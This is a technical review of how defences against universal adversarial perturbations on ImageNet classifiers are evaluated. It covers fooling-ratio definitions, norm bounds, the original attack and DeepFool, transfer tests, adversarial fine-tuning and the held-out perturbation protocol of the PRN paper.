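# How defences against universal adversarial perturbations are evaluated

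## Universal perturbations and the fooling ratio

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed pattern that changes an image classifier's output on most photographs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist for the leading classifiers of the time, and researchers have been proposing defences ever since. To test a defence, they have to choose which patterns to try, how to count a success, and how much the attacker knows. They have made these choices differently, and the same defence can look excellent or poor depending on them.

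### One pattern for every image

An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, and many of the tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50,000 validation images for testing. The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A perturbation is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image number by number.

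Earlier attacks solve a new optimisation problem for each photograph to find a tiny change that moves it into another category. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) calls this per-instance generation. A universal perturbation is computed once, on a sample of images, and then works on photographs that the attacker has never seen. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that a perturbation for a single image requires the exact input, whereas a universal one does not. This makes some physical attacks plausible. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, cite a demonstration in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera in effect adds a universal perturbation to every picture.

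A perturbation that has to work on thousands of images will rarely be the best one for any of them. Mummadi and colleagues prove that, under the same size limit, the expected loss (a measure of the classifier's error) that an attacker can cause with one shared perturbation never exceeds the loss from a separate perturbation for each image. This is because an attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every image can also choose the same one every time. Defending against universal perturbations is therefore easier than defending against attacks in general, and success at it is weak evidence about attacks on single images.

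### The norm bound

Without a limit on size the attacker could simply paint over the photograph. A norm bound sets the limit, usually in one of two ways:

$$\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i| \le \xi \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2} \le \xi .$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm measures its overall size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the limit ξ to 10 for ℓ∞ and 2,000 for ℓ2. The average ImageNet validation image has norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the corresponding image norm. Later papers often keep these values, sometimes in other units. Zhang, Benz and colleagues give the popular choice as 10/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1, in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021).

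The two limits allow different perturbations. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 numbers by exactly 10 satisfies the ℓ∞ bound, but its ℓ2 norm is about 3,880, nearly twice the usual ℓ2 limit. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changes each number by about 5 if it is spread evenly over the image, but the attacker can also concentrate it in a few pixels and change those much more.

A norm bound is an imperfect proxy for invisibility. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, remark that coarse patterns appear more visible than fine ones at the same norm. They also allow pixel values to change by up to 16, where most others allow 10, so their success rates are not directly comparable with results at the usual bound. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on planting hidden triggers in networks, adds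 the condition that perturbed pixels stay within the valid range, which in practice often means clipping them. A pixel value of 250 can rise by only 5, so the change that reaches the classifier varies a little from image to image, even though the pattern is fixed.

### Counting changed labels

Write $k(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. The fooling ratio of a perturbation $v$ on $n$ test images is the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds $v$:

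$$\mathrm{FR}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[k(x_i+v) \neq k(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. Zhang and colleagues call it the most widely adopted measure of a universal perturbation's strength. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their definition on it. For images from a distribution $\mu$, they require

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \|v\|_p \le \xi .$$

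With δ = 0.2, the perturbation has to change at least 80% of the labels.

Notation for the required fooling ratio varies between papers. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as δ and require δ ≥ 0.8, while Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, keep the original 1 − δ. Using δ = 0.8 in the original formula would require a perturbation to change only one label in five. Chaubey and colleagues replace δ with α and describe it as the desired accuracy on perturbed images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe δ in their algorithm. This description is loose because δ limits the share of unchanged labels. That share would equal the accuracy if the classifier labelled every clean image correctly, but no ImageNet classifier does.

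The fooling ratio does not use the true label. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat and the perturbation changes its answer to "dog", the attack counts as a success. Some papers count errors against the true label instead, and the name of the measure does not show which method a paper uses. The 2018 paper by Co and colleagues defines a "universal evasion rate" as the share of perturbed images that the network labels incorrectly. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) used the same name for the share of images whose predicted label changed, and stated that they were not interested in the true labels. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) again counts errors against the true labels.

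Images that a network already misclassifies without noise can account for most of the evasion rate. In the 2018 experiments, random noise had a median evasion rate of 27.0% on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network that gets 22.3% of the images wrong without noise.

Counting label changes removes those existing errors, but a meaningless pattern still scores above zero. Co and colleagues added random noise at an ℓ∞ bound of 12 in the 2019 experiments, and the median noise pattern changed 21.0% of VGG-19's labels and 25.8% of ResNet-50's, two other ImageNet networks. Gabor noise, a striped texture from computer graphics, reached medians of 55.5% and 46.8% with randomly drawn settings. An attacker with no skill could thus get a fooling ratio of about 20% on an undefended network, at least at that bound.

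### From changed labels to lost accuracy

People who use a classifier care about its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, but the fooling ratio does not determine accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy on clean images and $r$ the fooling ratio on the same images. Changing a correct label always lowers accuracy, but changing a wrong label may raise it or leave it the same.

In the worst case for the classifier, the changes fall on correctly labelled images as long as there are any left, and no wrong label improves. Accuracy drops to $a - r$, or to zero if $r$ exceeds $a$. In the best case the changes fall on wrongly labelled images and repair every one of them. If $r \le 1-a$, there are enough wrong labels to absorb all the changes, and accuracy rises to $a + r$. If $r$ is larger, all the wrong labels become right, and the remaining $r-(1-a)$ changes have to spoil correct ones, which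 leaves $1-(r-(1-a)) = 2-a-r$. The perturbed accuracy $a'$ therefore satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a-r) \;\le\; a' \;\le\; \begin{cases} a+r & \text{if } r \le 1-a,\\ 2-a-r & \text{if } r > 1-a.\end{cases}$$

If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 0.70 and a perturbation has a fooling ratio of 0.80 on it, the accuracy under attack can be anywhere from 0 to 0.50. To reach 0.50, the perturbation would have to correct all 30 mistakes in every hundred images while changing 50 of the 70 correct labels, which is very unlikely with 1,000 categories. If it corrects no mistakes, accuracy cannot exceed 0.20, because only the images with unchanged labels can still be right.

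Measured accuracies are well below the upper limit. Borkar and colleagues computed perturbations that change at least 80% of labels on 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, then measured the accuracy of five undefended networks on the 50,000 validation images. The range in the table follows from the inequality above at a fooling ratio of exactly 0.80.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Possible range at r = 0.80 | Measured accuracy under attack |
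|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.564 | 0 to 0.636 | 0.109 |
| VGG-F | 0.584 | 0 to 0.616 | 0.150 |
| VGG-16 | 0.684 | 0 to 0.516 | 0.240 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.686 | 0 to 0.514 | 0.260 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0 to 0.410 | 0.270 |

VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 all stay above 0.20 accuracy under the perturbations. Either the perturbations changed the predicted labels of somewhat fewer than 80% of the validation images, or they corrected some wrong predictions, or both. Accuracy also falls by quite different amounts at the same nominal fooling ratio, with CaffeNet keeping about a fifth of its clean accuracy and GoogLeNet more than a third.

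### Scoring a defended classifier

There are four main kinds of defence. Some correct the input. For example, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) of Akhtar and colleagues sits in front of the classifier and removes what it can of the perturbation. Others, like the "shadow classifiers" of Ruan and Dai, detect perturbed images and reject them. A third kind repairs internal features. Borkar and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and insert small trained units that restore the intermediate values most vulnerable to perturbation. The fourth kind retrains the classifier itself. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) do this in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, using a set of clean images no larger than 5% of the original training set. These kinds can overlap. For example, Akhtar and colleagues also train a detector, which they use to decide which images to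 correct.

Researchers used the fooling ratio to measure attacks before they used it to score defences, and it does not fully suit defences. If a defence rejects images, evaluators need an extra convention for counting them, because the formula does not cover images without a label.

A low fooling ratio means little without the classifier's accuracy on clean images. A defence that replaced the classifier with one that labels every image "goldfish" would have a fooling ratio of zero, because no perturbation could change the label, but its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set would be 0.1%. Real defences can also lose some accuracy, because anything that makes a classifier less sensitive to small patterns may also make it less sensitive to the object in the picture. Borkar and colleagues criticise image compression and similar treatments of the input for leaving artefacts in clean images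 and reducing accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues plot robustness against clean accuracy over many settings of their defence, and Sun and colleagues list the change in clean accuracy next to their attack scores.

The reference label causes subtler trouble. With a defence in place there are two classifiers, the undefended $k$ and the defended $D$, and either can supply the label that the attacker is supposed to change:

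$$r_D = \Pr\big[D(x+v)\neq D(x)\big], \qquad r_k = \Pr\big[D(x+v)\neq k(x)\big].$$

The two conditions are the same on any image where $D$ and $k$ agree before the attack, so the scores can differ by at most the share of clean images on which $D$ and $k$ disagree. Suppose the defence changes the labels of 10 out of 100 clean images, and the perturbation leaves those 10 new labels unchanged but changes the labels of 5 other images. Then $r_D$ is 5% and $r_k$ is 15%.

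Both versions have drawbacks. Taking the reference from the undefended network exposes the goldfish classifier, whose $r_k$ is close to 100%, but it also penalises a defence for improving on the original network. If the 10 altered labels corrected mistakes, all 10 would still count as fooled. Akhtar and colleagues use the undefended network's label on the clean image as the target for their PRN, and say they do not seek to improve on it. Running the original universal attack against a defended network gives $r_D$ instead, because the algorithm compares that network's own labels with and without the perturbation. Accuracy against the true labels needs no reference network, and the restoration accuracy that Akhtar and colleagues proposed is based on accuracy.

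### Three attackers

A defended classifier's score also depends on what the attacker knows and can access. An attacker unaware of the defence computes the perturbation against the undefended classifier. An attacker without access to the classifier can compute the perturbation on another network and rely on it transferring, which works fairly often. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels of five other networks, although one computed for GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% to 46.2% of the labels of other networks. The most dangerous attacker has full access to the defended system and computes a new perturbation with the defence in place.

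The usual terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" blur these cases. The 2018 taxonomy of Co and colleagues classes an attacker who builds a similar network and transfers perturbations from it as grey-box. Ding, Thakur and Li (2020), in *AdvFoolGen*, reserve "gray-box" for someone who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, and call attacks through a substitute network "black-box". "White-box" is even more ambiguous, because a claim of robustness to white-box attacks can refer to an attacker who is unaware of the defence or to one with full access to it. Borkar and colleagues, for example, use the term for tests in which the perturbation comes from the same network that the defence protects, so their ordinary white-box attacker has never seen the defence. They call an attack by someone who has seen it a "secondary" attack.

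Ding and colleagues, whose own attack makes a separate image for each input, object that a fooling ratio against an undefended network cannot show whether an attack would survive even a simple defence. The same objection applies to evaluations of defences, because a good score against perturbations made without knowledge of the defence does not measure what an attacker could do after studying it.

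Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the attacker has studied the defence. Akhtar and colleagues suggest keeping the PRN secret. They concede in a footnote that the PRN and the classifier together may be open to stronger attacks if it is not secret, though they expect their detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily. Mummadi and colleagues criticise the PRN and the shadow classifiers for needing extra computation, but consider it a more severe fault that both assume an attacker who does not know about the defence. Borkar and colleagues think that a real attacker may not have even partial knowledge of a defence, but run the secondary attack anyway.

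There is a strong case for testing a defence against an attacker with full access, since that attacker can do everything a less informed one can, including reuse an old perturbation unchanged. If the attack has little effect, the result is harder to interpret. Nobody can compute the worst perturbation for a large network exactly, so the test gives only the worst one the search found, and the network's true robustness may be lower than the reported figure.

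## 2016 and 2017: the first measurements and the first test of a defence

The paper that introduced universal perturbations also contains the first test of a defence against them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on ten perturbations, then computed a new one against the retrained network, so their attacker had full access to the defended system. The new perturbation still changed the predicted label for about three in four images. Judging this result requires knowing how the attack works and what it does to undefended networks.

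### The original universal attack

The attack builds one perturbation $v$ out of many small pushes. It starts from $v = 0$ and a set $X$ of images, and goes through the images one by one:

1. Add the current $v$ to the image $x_i$ and compare the network's label with its label for the clean image. If the two differ, move on to the next image.
2. If they agree, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label.
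3. Add this push to $v$, and if the sum breaks the norm bound, replace it with the nearest perturbation that satisfies the bound.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \ \text{ subject to } \ k(x_i+v+r)\neq k(x_i), \qquad v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}(v+\Delta v_i),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}$ is the projection back inside the bound. Under the ℓ2 bound, projecting means shrinking the whole perturbation until its norm is 2,000. Under the ℓ∞ bound it means clipping, so that any change above 10 becomes 10 and any change below −10 becomes −10. After each full pass, the algorithm computes the fooling ratio on $X$. It stops if the ratio has reached the target 1 − δ, and otherwise starts another pass.

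Step 2 is a hard problem in its own right, because nobody can compute the smallest label-changing push for a deep network exactly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already proposed a fast approximation, and the universal attack uses it. The network gives every class a score, and its label is the class with the highest score. For each other class $k$, let $f'_k$ be the score of $k$ minus the score of the current label, and let $w'_k$ be the gradient of that difference, meaning the direction in which it grows fastest. If the scores were linear functions of the pixels, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ would be $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ with the smallest such distance and takes the step

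$$r = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l ,$$

which would land exactly on the boundary. Since the scores are not really linear, it recomputes everything at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The final push is 2% longer than the sum of the steps, in order to cross the boundary and not just touch it. The method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest push, although its pushes were about five times smaller than those of an earlier one-step method on small-image networks, and smaller still on ImageNet.

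The universal attack relies on the same approximation and adds others. An update that changes the label of one image can restore the label of an earlier one, and so can the projection, so the algorithm needs several passes. It stops once it finds a perturbation that reaches the target fooling ratio, even if a stronger one exists within the bound. As written, it never stops if it cannot reach the target. This rarely matters on an undefended network, but an evaluator who attacks a well-defended network has to choose when to give up, and the reported fooling ratio depends on that choice.

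### Fooling ratios on unseen images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbations on 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They did this for six networks under both norm bounds.

| Network | ℓ2 ≤ 2,000: images used | ℓ2 ≤ 2,000: unseen images | ℓ∞ ≤ 10: images used | ℓ∞ ≤ 10: unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
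| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

Testing on unseen images matters because the attack adjusts about 150,000 numbers and stops only when the perturbation works well on the images used to compute it. A high fooling ratio on those images could come from a pattern fitted to them, which would not be universal. In the table, the fooling ratio is at most 2.4 percentage points lower on the unseen images, and in three cases it is slightly higher, so there is hardly any overfitting with 10,000 images.

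Perturbations computed on fewer images are weaker but can still be effective. One computed for GoogLeNet on only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the network's predicted labels for more than 30% of the validation images. An attacker therefore needs much less data than the network's owner used for training.

The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 has the highest fooling ratio under ℓ2 and nearly the lowest under ℓ∞. A defence could likewise do better under one bound than the other, so a score under one bound does not show how well it does under both. Under ℓ∞, the fooling ratios for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are below 80% even on the images used to compute the perturbation. Those two runs must have had a target below 80% or ended before reaching their target.

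For comparison, the researchers added random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 to the validation images. These changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, while the universal perturbation of the same norm changed about 85%. The researchers also tried a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet image, all scaled to the same norm. All three changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation.

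The 10% baseline is lower than the 21% to 26% that Co and colleagues later measured for random noise, but their limit allowed larger noise. A perturbation that changes every number by that limit, 12, has an ℓ2 norm of about 4,660. The baseline applies only to one bound and one network, so it is not comparable with the 93.7% for VGG-F, which was measured under the ℓ∞ bound.

Random noise is so weak because almost none of it points towards a given image's nearest decision boundary. It must have a norm of about 20,000, ten times the bound, to change the label of a typical image. A perturbation made for a single image can be far smaller. In the DeepFool experiments, the average perturbation for CaffeNet had 0.27% of the image's norm, roughly a fifteenth of the 4% that the universal bound allows. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that a distortion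 of 4% is often slightly visible. This is why the literature calls universal perturbations "quasi-imperceptible".

### Transfer to other networks

In the transfer tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the ℓ∞ perturbations transferred best to related networks. The perturbation for VGG-16 changed 73.1% of VGG-19's labels, and the one for CaffeNet changed 74.0% of VGG-F's. Transfer between less similar networks was weaker and not symmetric. VGG-16's perturbation changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but GoogLeNet's perturbation changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's.

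A fair transfer test of a defence compares the defended and undefended networks under the same transferred perturbation. Undefended VGG-16 has a fooling ratio of 78.3% under its own perturbation and half that under GoogLeNet's. If an evaluator gave VGG-16 a defence that did nothing, tested it with GoogLeNet's perturbation and compared the result with 78.3%, the defence would appear to lower the fooling ratio by 39 points.

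But a perturbation sometimes does more damage when transferred to another network. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), a perturbation computed only on GoogLeNet lowered that network's accuracy by 29.2% and ResNet-50's by 45.2%. It also lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, by 22.9%.

Kühne and Tödtli (2020) independently tried to repeat the original measurements in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, with mixed results. They used the same bound (ℓ∞ ≤ 10) and the same numbers of images, but had to choose their own copies of the networks because the original paper does not specify the weights.

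| Network tested | Own perturbation: original | Own perturbation: repeated | VGG-16's perturbation: original | VGG-16's perturbation: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 90% | 63% | 46% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 82% | 57% | 60% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 59% | (same) | (same) |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% | 73% | 52% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 73% | 63% | 38% |

The perturbations looked like the original ones, and Kühne and Tödtli attributed the differences to configuration details. They had to work out several settings that the original paper hardly documents, such as how many of the 1,000 classes DeepFool considers when looking for the nearest boundary. Checking all 1,000 was too slow. They also stopped after 20 passes instead of at a target ratio. Their written procedure shrinks the whole perturbation when it gets too large, whereas the original projection under ℓ∞ clips only the numbers that exceed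 the bound. If their code followed that written procedure, this may explain part of the gap.

On VGG-16, the two implementations of nominally the same attack differ by 19 points with no defence involved, which is enough to distort the evaluation of a defence. An evaluator therefore has to run the same implementation on the network with and without the defence. If the evaluator took the undefended figure from the 2016 paper and computed only the defended one, a weaker implementation of the attack could make the defence look more effective than it is.

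### Many perturbations for one network

The attack goes through its images in some order, and a different order leads to different pushes and so to a different perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images five times and got five perturbations for GoogLeNet. To compare two of them, they computed the normalised inner product

$$\frac{\langle v, w\rangle}{\|v\|_2\,\|w\|_2},$$

which is 1 if the perturbations are identical up to scale and 0 if they are at right angles. It did not exceed 0.1 for any pair, which corresponds to an angle of at least 84 degrees. This was an observation about the output of the algorithm, not a condition that anyone imposed. Akhtar and colleagues later turned it into a rule by capping the inner product at 0.15.

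Nevertheless, the five perturbations have similar textures. Two patterns can share a texture and still have a low inner product, because the inner product compares them pixel by pixel. For example, if a pattern of regular stripes is moved sideways by a quarter of its period, its texture stays the same, but its inner product with the original is about zero. An inner product of 0.1 is also much larger than chance would typically produce, which is around 0.003 for two random vectors with 150,000 entries. The perturbations point in different directions, but the low inner products do not show that they exploit different weaknesses of the network.

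There is good evidence that universal perturbations have a common source. For each of many validation images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes CaffeNet's label. This perturbation meets the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near that image. They scaled these perturbations to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell quickly, which means that a small number of directions captures much of what the perturbations have in common. They would have fallen slowly if the boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations.

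The researchers then drew a random vector, again with a norm of 2,000, from the subspace spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that they had not used to find the subspace, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and about 85% for the attack itself. Restricting the draw to 100 directions out of some 150,000 therefore makes a random vector almost four times as effective, and the rest of the attack's effect comes from the choice of a good direction.

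Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) give a fuller explanation in a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. They first assume that decision boundaries are flat near each image. They prove that if the smallest pushes across the boundary lie close to a subspace of $m$ dimensions for almost all images, there is a single direction along which most images change label when moved a distance of order $\sqrt{m}$, either forwards or backwards. This distance is measured in units of the distance to the boundary. For random noise, it is of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The result accounts for linear classifiers, but for deep networks $m$ is too large to explain the small perturbations that the attack finds.

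Their second model therefore includes curvature. If a boundary bends towards the image along some direction, a shorter step in that direction will reach it. They show that small universal perturbations must exist if many images share such directions. The proof also gives a method for constructing these perturbations, which is to find the directions in which the boundary curves most on average and draw a random vector from the subspace they span. They tested this method on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With only 100 training images used to find the subspace, the random vectors changed nearly 85% of the validation labels. This was comparable to the original attack, which needed at least 2,000 images. The example vectors they show had inner products below 0.1 with one another.

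This makes a defence harder to build. At least on LeNet, an attacker who knows the right subspace can generate as many strong perturbations as they like, so a network could not learn them all one after another.

### Retraining VGG-F on ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple form of adversarial training as a defence. They computed a pool of 10 universal perturbations for VGG-F, a network whose labels the attack had changed on 93.7% of the validation images. They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training from the existing weights for five more passes over the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving a perturbation drawn at random from the pool.

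They added $\alpha v$ to each image rather than the full perturbation $v$, where $\alpha$ was the smallest factor that changed the network's label for that image. They found that this made the network less prone to overfitting than adding the same fixed pattern every time.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then ran the original attack from scratch against the fine-tuned network, with the usual ℓ∞ bound of 10. The new perturbation had a fooling ratio of 76.2% on the validation set. They repeated the whole procedure, with a new pool of 10 perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network and another five passes of training, and the next recomputed perturbation reached 80.0%. Their conference poster adds a third round and lists the fooling ratios as 93% before fine-tuning, then 76, 80 and 79%, under the heading "Feedbacking does not help!" The fine-tuning also slightly increased the network's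 error on clean images.

That heading slightly understates the gain from the first round of fine-tuning, which raised the share of labels the attack left unchanged from 6.3% to 23.8%. But a classifier that changes its answer on three images out of four is of no practical use, and the later rounds brought no further gain. The rise in the fooling rate from 76.2% to 80.0% does not show that the second round did harm. The paper describes a single new perturbation for each test and gives no spread over repeated attacks. Reshuffling the images is enough to produce a different perturbation, so some of the difference may be chance.

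Recomputing the perturbation after fine-tuning tests whether the network can resist perturbations it hasn't seen, because the attack uses the fine-tuned network's gradients to search for any remaining weakness. An easier test would have been to add the same 10 perturbations used in fine-tuning to the validation images and count the changed labels. A network could do very well on that test by learning to ignore those 10 patterns, even if it were still vulnerable to others.

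Suppose the ten perturbations are at right angles to one another, and a new one has a normalised inner product of 0.1 with each. Only a tenth of its squared length then lies in the directions that the ten span, so a defence that erased all ten directions would still leave the new perturbation with about 95% of its length. Fine-tuning does not literally erase directions, and the figure of 0.1 comes from GoogLeNet, not VGG-F. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the failure in the same way in their 2017 analysis. They say the network may become robust to some directions in the curved subspace while perturbations along others still fool it. They suggest suppressing the whole subspace during training, but leave this to future work.

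Others have reached similar conclusions. Zhang and colleagues call the gain in robustness marginal and expect such a network to resist only the fixed perturbations it was trained on. Mummadi and colleagues think the network probably overfits to the pool of perturbations, which stays the same throughout training. Their own defence computes new perturbations as the network trains.

Replaying known perturbations is still a useful test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published precomputed perturbations for standard ImageNet networks along with their code, so an attacker with no expertise can download one and add it to any picture. A defence should at least stop that attacker. Replaying also takes little computation, whereas recomputing a perturbation requires a new search for every version of the defended network. At DeepFool's 2015 speed of about half a second per image for CaffeNet on a modest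 graphics card, one pass over 10,000 images could take up to an hour and a half. Faster attacks soon shortened the search. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) proposed one that learns a perturbation 13 times faster than the standard method.

Even the recomputed score of 76.2% is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve against the fine-tuned VGG-F. The original attack stops once it reaches its target fooling ratio, and the researchers do not state the target for this test. If it was 80%, the attack on the second-round network may have stopped because it reached the target, not because a higher ratio was impossible. Later attacks are also much stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the original attack has a fooling ratio of 78.3% on undefended VGG-16 and 78.9% on GoogLeNet, while the best later results are 97.4% and 90.5%. They attribute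 part of the original attack's weakness to DeepFool, because the smallest change that fools the network on one image is not the most useful contribution to a perturbation that has to work on all images.

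## 2018: building a set of strong, distinct and held-out perturbations

A compromise between replaying known perturbations and recomputing them is to compute a batch in advance, train the defence on most of the batch and test it on the rest. Akhtar and colleagues tested the PRN this way in a 2018 paper published at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

Held-out perturbations are those the evaluator keeps out of training. A defence that works against them has learned something more general than a list of patterns. How general that is depends on how strong the held-out perturbations are and how much they differ from the training ones, so Akhtar and colleagues set one rule for strength and another for difference.

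### The recipe

Akhtar and colleagues defended CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet because they could feasibly compute enough perturbations for these networks. For each network, they applied the original universal attack to 10,000 random images to compute 50 perturbations, 25 with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 and 25 with an ℓ∞ norm of 10.

Every perturbation needed a fooling ratio of at least 0.8, and the dot product of any two perturbations of the same type could not exceed 0.15. The researchers randomly picked 20 perturbations from each set of 25 for training and kept the other 5 for testing.

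They also randomly split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They took five 224 × 224 pixel crops from each training image and added a randomly chosen training perturbation to each crop with a probability of one half, so the PRN trained on about 100,000 clean and 100,000 perturbed crops. They trained it separately on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, which produced two versions of the defence for each network.

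### What each rule prevents

The minimum fooling ratio of 0.8 keeps weak perturbations out of the test. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of clean images correctly and the test perturbation is no more effective than random noise, changing about 20% of the labels. The classifier would still be right on at least 50% of the images without any defence, so a useless defence could appear to work.

But the minimum fooling ratio applies to the undefended network, not to the PRN and the classifier together, and individual perturbations can exceed it. In 2016, the ℓ∞ attack was much stronger on CaffeNet and VGG-F than on GoogLeNet. If the 2018 perturbations were similar, the three defences were tested against attacks of quite different strength. Akhtar and colleagues do not list the fooling ratios of the individual perturbations.

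The cap of 0.15 is meant to keep near-copies from appearing on both sides of the split. If two of the 25 perturbations were almost identical, a random 20/5 split would have a one-in-three chance of separating them, and the test would then effectively include a training perturbation. The researchers say the cap makes the perturbations significantly different and so removes a potential bias.

They state the cap only for perturbations of the same type, but they also train the PRN on one type and test it on the other. In those tests, the stated rules don't prevent an ℓ∞ test perturbation from closely resembling an ℓ2 training perturbation.

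Splitting the images keeps memorisation from inflating the test results. A large enough PRN could learn to recognise particular training photographs under the noise and restore their labels without learning anything about perturbations, but it cannot do this for 10,000 photographs it has never seen.

### Where the images came from

Akhtar and colleagues computed the perturbations on 10,000 images from the same 50,000 that supplied the training and test images, but they do not say how many of these were test images. If they drew the 10,000 independently, about 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were also used to compute the perturbations. The overlap would be complete if they used the test images themselves, and zero if they used only images from the 40,000 in the training set.

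An overlap would probably make the test harder for the defence, since a perturbation tends to work a little better on the images used to compute it. The effect is likely to be small, because the 2016 perturbations worked almost as well on unseen images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and later Borkar and colleagues, avoided an overlap by computing their perturbations on ImageNet training images.

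More importantly, the training and test perturbations have a lot in common. All 50 perturbations for a network came from one attack on that network and, the description suggests, from one sample of 10,000 images. Akhtar and colleagues do not say what they changed between runs. It may have been only the order of the images, which had been enough to produce different perturbations for GoogLeNet in 2016. The held-out perturbations therefore come from the same source as the ones used to train the defence. Success against them is good evidence that the defence will work on other perturbations from that source, but much weaker evidence that it will work on perturbations from another attack.

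Akhtar and colleagues also omit some smaller details. They do not say whether they measured the fooling ratio on the images used for the attack or on others. A perturbation that only just reached 0.8 on the attack images could fall slightly below that on the test images. They also do not say how many perturbations they discarded for breaking a rule. They describe a single random split into 20 and 5, so their results do not show how much the scores depend on which five perturbations were in the test.

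### What a cap of 0.15 means

Akhtar and colleagues write "dot product" without saying that they normalised the perturbations first, but they almost certainly did. Two perturbations that each have an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 have a raw dot product of 4,000,000 times the cosine of the angle between them, so capping it at 0.15 would require them to be almost exactly perpendicular. Borkar and colleagues, who reuse the rule, call the quantity a normalised inner product. The rest of this geometry is derived under that assumption and is not a finding of the 2018 paper.

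For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle, so a cap of 0.15 requires an angle of at least 81.4 degrees. Random vectors with 150,528 entries are typically much closer to a right angle, with an inner product of about 0.003, roughly a fiftieth of the cap. The inner products between the five GoogLeNet perturbations from 2016 had stayed below 0.1 without any rule, so the cap may have excluded few or no perturbations.

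The rule, as Akhtar and colleagues word it, also has no lower limit, so it allows both a pattern and its exact negative, whose inner product of −1 is below 0.15. Capping the absolute value would exclude such pairs, and the researchers may have done so without mentioning it.

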